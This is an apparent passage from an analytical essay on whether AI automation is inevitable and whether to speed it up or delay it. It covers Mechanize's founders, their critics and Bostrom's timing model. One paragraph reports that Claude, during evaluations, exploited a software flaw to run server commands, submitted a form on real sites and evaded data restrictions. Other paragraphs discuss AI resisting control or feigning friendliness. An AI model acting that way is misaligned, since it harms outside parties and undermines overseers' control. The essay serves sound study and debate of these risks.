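- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. The taboo on research was fragile, however. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.
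- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first such trial for a covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job for nearly the same price. This is reasonable, but the price of nuclear power is partly a result of the restraint. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led countries to build fewer plants and learn less from building them. If construction had continued, coal might not look like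 such a good substitute today.

AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness in its evidence, which is that nobody knows who could have captured the gains. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned Pfizer much more money. Mechanize's claim is about advantages to whoever adopts a technology, but most of these gains would have gone to the public. AI Impacts expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering, which should make AI harder to restrain.

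### Could any evidence count against the claim?

Barnett and colleagues accept only human cloning as an apparent counterexample. They argue that it became feasible only about a generation ago, and that even fully developed cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Drago thinks replies like these make the thesis unfalsifiable, meaning no evidence could count against it. If people build a technology, its advantage must have been decisive. If they don't, either its advantage wasn't decisive or not enough time has passed.

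He is right about time, because a ban that is still in force can't disprove the claim that bans only delay things if the claim sets no limit on the delay. He is less right about substitutes, because anyone can compare the price of coal power with the price of nuclear power without knowing which one a country banned. The founders could make their claim testable by saying beforehand how large an advantage has to be, how soon it has to come, and how long people would have to resist it before the claim failed. They haven't, and they could interpret words like "quick" and "overwhelming" in many ways.

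Other critics stress how much history can depend on one person. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. Historical accidents can cancel out, though some people conclude that they accumulate and drive possible histories further apart. Nobody can predict one roll of a die, but the average of a thousand rolls will almost certainly be close to 3.5. Accidents fail to cancel out only when a few of them outweigh all the rest, as a nuclear war would. Petrov's case is therefore a good reason to doubt that civilisation must keep advancing, but a weaker reason to doubt that an advancing civilisation will find the same technologies.

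*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a writer who also believes that technology largely shapes society, grants that some outcomes are fixed but argues that how they come about still matters. It holds that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully, while India's independence came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead.

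The historical record also comes from a world in which countries coordinated badly. If they get better at making agreements and checking that others keep them, past failures will be a poorer guide. Countries could improve in this way, but if it takes them a century, that wouldn't help much with a technology that arrives in ten years.

### Building the alternative first

People can also influence technology without banning anything. One approach, called differential technological development, is to advance protective or beneficial technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Drago sees no reason, for example, why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them.

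Drago's main example is renewable energy. For a long time wind and solar power cost more than fossil fuels. Governments subsidised them because of climate change, manufacturers got better at making turbines and panels as they made more, and wind and solar became cheap enough to compete. He also mentions the American moon programme, which gave makers of integrated circuits a stable early market. Neither outcome required anyone to give up a decisive advantage.

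Renewables are strong evidence against a fixed order of development, because public money clearly changed which energy sources became cheap and when, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A kettle works the same on electricity from coal or wind, so buyers gave up nothing by switching once renewables were cheap enough. AI that assists workers has to compete with AI that replaces them, and employers who choose the assistive kind still have to pay wages.

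### Replacing workers or assisting them

To explain why they expect replacement to win, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning a room. One is to give a human cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm. The other is to build a robot that cleans the whole room alone. However good the tools are, every room still needs a person, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots and send them to a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

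If such robots clean as well as people do and cost less, many customers will choose them. The example assumes robots will reach this point, but doesn't show how soon or for which jobs. People may also want a human for some work. Parents, for example, might prefer a human childminder to a perfectly competent machine, so a technology that could replace every worker might still not replace them all.

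Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI has an internal logic favouring automation. They think automation is sometimes good, but that computer scientists put too much effort into it, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of their field's culture. They propose research on "white-box" agents, AI systems that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can step in and change them. They also want agents that respond fast enough for real conversation, since someone who has to wait twenty minutes for each answer is delegating rather than collaborating.

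To show why form matters, Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where AI learned to produce finished programs that no human could read. Programmers would have little left to do. In the real world, AI writes code that people can inspect and edit, largely because programmers have published so much of their work, including its intermediate steps. Law and medicine have no comparable public record, so somebody would have to collect one. The same data could train AI to replace lawyers and doctors, as Unger and Narayanan recognise, so collecting it wouldn't settle which kind of AI people get.

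Meanwhile, AI is getting much better at doing whole jobs alone. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This makes it hard to dismiss full automation as technically unpromising, at least for computer-based work. But the index doesn't score people and AI working together, so it can't show whether collaboration or full automation would do better with equal investment. It also measures systems that companies chose to build, and many of those companies were trying to automate work.

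Drago, whose own company is developing AI to work on behalf of individuals, thinks assistance can compete with automation. He argues that far more people will want tools that keep them employable than there are firms seeking to automate, so the makers of those tools can sell more and improve faster. That seems optimistic, because one large firm can outspend thousands of individual customers. He also warns that the order of development matters. If people lose their wages to automation first, the market for assistance may shrink before the tools become good enough to compete.

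## Would inevitability justify speeding up?

Even if the Mechanize founders are right that somebody will eventually automate nearly all work, whatever anyone does now, people still have to decide whether to speed automation up, slow it down or do neither. Accelerationists have three arguments for speeding it up: resistance is futile, someone else will do the work of anyone who holds back, and people will die because of delay.

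### Futility

Slowing AI down is futile only if it changes nothing, including when the technology arrives. Barnett and colleagues don't claim that it changes nothing, since they grant that barriers can delay a technology. A delay can be well worth having even when the outcome is certain, as when people take blood pressure medication to postpone death.

The essay ends with a job ad: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago asks why something inevitable would need recruits. He compares the founders to Marx, who thought the laws of history made revolution inevitable but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to Calvin, who preached to people whose fate he believed God had already decided.

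This objection is only half right. The founders can consistently believe that full automation is certain and work to bring it sooner, just as someone who needs the car tomorrow has a good reason to shovel snow that will melt by spring. But if the founders can change when automation arrives, other people might be able to delay it.

The founders could reply that slowing AI is much harder than speeding it up. One company can speed up the whole field by making a discovery that others copy, whereas a slowdown needs every leading developer to hold back, probably in more than one country. That is a good reason to expect many attempts at a slowdown to fail, but it doesn't make them futile.

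### If someone else would do it anyway

Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution themselves or wait for others to start it. If others would do the same work at the same time, Mechanize does neither harm nor good by joining in, because the cures and the wealth would arrive just as soon without it. If Mechanize does bring the date forward, it can take credit for the earlier benefits, but it is also responsible for any extra danger.

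Most cases fall somewhere in between. When an engineer turns down a job, the company hires the next candidate, who may be almost as good. Drago thinks AI has too few talented people for such replacement to work well, and cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and then half a billion more when he refused. Such offers, along with Google's pursuit of Mechanize's small staff, suggest that companies don't see the best people as interchangeable. They are weaker evidence that these people affect when the technology arrives, since a company might pay a fortune to get ahead of a rival even if the field as a whole moved no faster.

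Replaceability can also support the argument that a careful developer should take part because a careless one would otherwise take its place. The Mechanize founders can't easily use this argument because they believe people will develop the same technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses, which leaves little for a careful developer to improve.

Drago also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, and likens "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". Someone who steals an unlocked bicycle can't defend himself by saying another thief was coming. But the comparison to theft assumes that the work is harmful, and the founders think it will do enormous good. So the argument depends on whether finishing the work sooner would do more good than harm.

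### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen says that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". Barnett and his co-founders promise cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, along with material abundance and perhaps an end to chronic pain. These benefits are the best reason to speed up, and that reason doesn't depend on AI being inevitable.

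"Murder" is the wrong word for deaths that result from slowing AI down. A regulator who makes a company test a vaccine for six months is trying to prevent deaths, even though people may die waiting if the vaccine turns out to be safe. Anyone who wants to slow AI down should still count the deaths from delay as a harm.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or roughly 60 million a year. That is about 0.7% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. If AI ended all death, that many people would die because of a year's delay. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.3%.

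AI probably wouldn't prevent every death, and the break-even point falls in proportion:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cut in extinction risk that justifies one year's delay | Cut that justifies ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Half | 0.4 points | 3.7 points |
| A tenth | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |

The relevant share is what AI would eventually prevent and slower medical research would not. New treatments might take decades to reach everyone, but this doesn't lower the total much, because a year's delay pushes the whole process back by a year.

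The table also counts every death equally. That is fair if AI stops people ageing, since an 80-year-old would then gain about as much as a child. If AI only cures particular diseases, the 80-year-old might gain ten years, while the average person would lose about forty to extinction. Counting years of life instead of lives would then make delay look even less harmful.

Barnett accepts this kind of trade-off. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), he says he would gladly delay AI by a year to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would not delay it by a decade to cut the risk by one point. The top row of the table supports both choices, but the second depends on AI preventing most deaths. If it prevented only a tenth, a decade's delay would be worth a one-point cut. Barnett also says a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, but about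 600 million people die in ten years at the present rate.

Bostrom builds a fuller model, still counting only people alive today. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it when:

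(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Developers could also delay launching superintelligence without giving it up, so Bostrom works out how long to wait if safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of about eight months. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and launching immediately is best under the model unless disaster is almost certain.

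Some of these waits are probably much too short. Bostrom assumes everyone has the same risk of dying every year, and for people to have 40 years left on average, that risk must be 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The real figure is about 0.73%, because most people die late in life. With 0.73%, the same model lengthens the eight-month wait to nearly twelve years. Twelve years is somewhat too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, but the best wait is still likely to be many years.

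Accelerationists could find a better argument in Bostrom's later models. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so it may be best to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes or to less scrupulous countries. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, causing a dangerous jump in capabilities when it ends. These are serious objections to pausing early, but Bostrom's plan requires companies to stop just when they have the most to gain from continuing, and racing to that point could make it harder for them to stop.

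### Future generations and consent

Extinction looks far worse if future people count. If it also prevented 100 billion future lives, a year's delay would break even by cutting extinction risk by about 0.06 percentage points, rather than 0.7. Bostrom once estimated that far more than 10^23 people could eventually live if humanity spread through space. With that many lives at stake, almost any reduction in risk would justify almost any delay.

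Barnett replies that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, so we should give more weight to the effects we can foresee. He also argues that an AI capable of destroying humanity would probably survive and might build a civilisation of its own. The disaster would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but intelligent life would continue. He thinks it is confused to assume that machines can't be conscious or matter morally.

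The first reply is a reasonable warning against precise forecasts, but we can easily predict that if everyone dies, there will be no human descendants. The second reply helps only if the AI's civilisation would be worth having, and the AI's having just killed eight billion people would be a reason to doubt that. Still, a reader who rejects both replies doesn't have to decide every question by counting 10^23 hypothetical people. Counting only the next few generations already makes delay considerably more attractive.

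In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores consent. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but surgeons ask the patient first. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He suspects that most people would refuse, in strong language, a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse.

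Barnett would say that caution isn't neutral either, because governments can impose it only by restricting people's freedom. The sick people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it any more than others have agreed to the risk. This is a fair reply, but most people could still change their minds after a delay, which they couldn't do after extinction.

### Does delay make AI safer?

Barnett wants acceleration mainly because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. If he is right about delay, the break-even calculation favours speed even if the benefits are small.

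Many critics concerned about safety think extra time would help, because researchers could learn to test and control AI systems and governments could prepare for them. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. If advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including its builders, companies and countries have little to gain from building it first.

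Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more extreme case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that nothing suggests such a sudden change. They expect a long middle period when AI, rather like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. People could find and fix problems during that period, as they did with cars and planes. OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables, and that their theory fits any observation,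 since they can dismiss a friendly AI as merely pretending.

This last complaint is largely fair, though a theory can be hard to test and still be true. Neither side can use evidence from today's systems to settle what much more capable ones will do. GPT-5's success is no better a guide to superintelligence than the failures Yudkowsky and Soares list.

The argument from trial and error also supports a steady pace better than a fast one. Engineers need time between versions to notice a fault, understand it and fix it. A complete halt would interrupt this process, as Barnett says, but a slower pace would give engineers more time for each round. One reader of his essay similarly argued that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick.

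A recent example partly supports both sides. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some cases involved American government websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported that summer. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

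This is roughly what the Mechanize founders would predict. The faults were visible, the damage was small and the company responded. But the company responded after Claude had already acted on other people's websites, and it removed access rather than showing that Claude would behave better next time. If a future model could do serious damage on its first attempt, or hide what it had done, learning from incidents after they happen would be much less reassuring. The incidents show that models can work around limits while still under test, though they don't show that a model with those abilities is coming.

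Trial and error may also miss harms that build up slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose control without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. When a factory replaces its last worker, for example, nothing has malfunctioned, so engineers have no fault to fix.

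Full automation, which Mechanize wants, would create this situation. Drago reports that Barnett himself has estimated a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100 years. The founders expect people to live well anyway on investments, government payments and charity, and point out that rich countries already redistribute a lot of income. Drago answers that countries that live off oil often neglect their citizens because the state doesn't need the citizens' work. Today's redistribution happens in countries where people can still vote, strike and take their skills elsewhere, so it is a poor guide to a world where they can do less of this. Delay would help only if people used the time to secure a lasting share of the wealth and power.

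### Is the timing still open?

Some of the people building AI now say they want limits on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits measured by perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely words. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

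Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two leading companies are therefore discussing how to pace AI, which would be strange if they thought nobody could affect the timing. But discussion commits them to little, and a company in the lead may like limits that hold back its rivals.

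Even companies that want to slow down face obstacles. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Spending commitments are another obstacle. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years. A company has to pay for a lease whether or not it slows down, so each new commitment makes slowing down more expensive.

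Belief in inevitability can also be an obstacle to a pause. Suppose five companies would each pause if they expected the other four to do so. If all five believe a pause is impossible, none will pause, and each will take the others' continued work as proof that it was right.

Belief in inevitability may have influenced how the American Senate approached AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, knew that some experts wanted a pause but said "I don't think it's going to happen", because companies were in a gold rush. Leach concludes that Blumenthal ruled out laws that would slow AI down because he believed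 its development was inevitable.

Leach's reading is plausible, but she interpreted what people said and didn't measure what changed their minds. Blumenthal may simply have made a sound prediction about companies that stood to make a lot of money. He also chaired a subcommittee that could propose rules for those companies, so his prediction was partly about what he and his colleagues would do.
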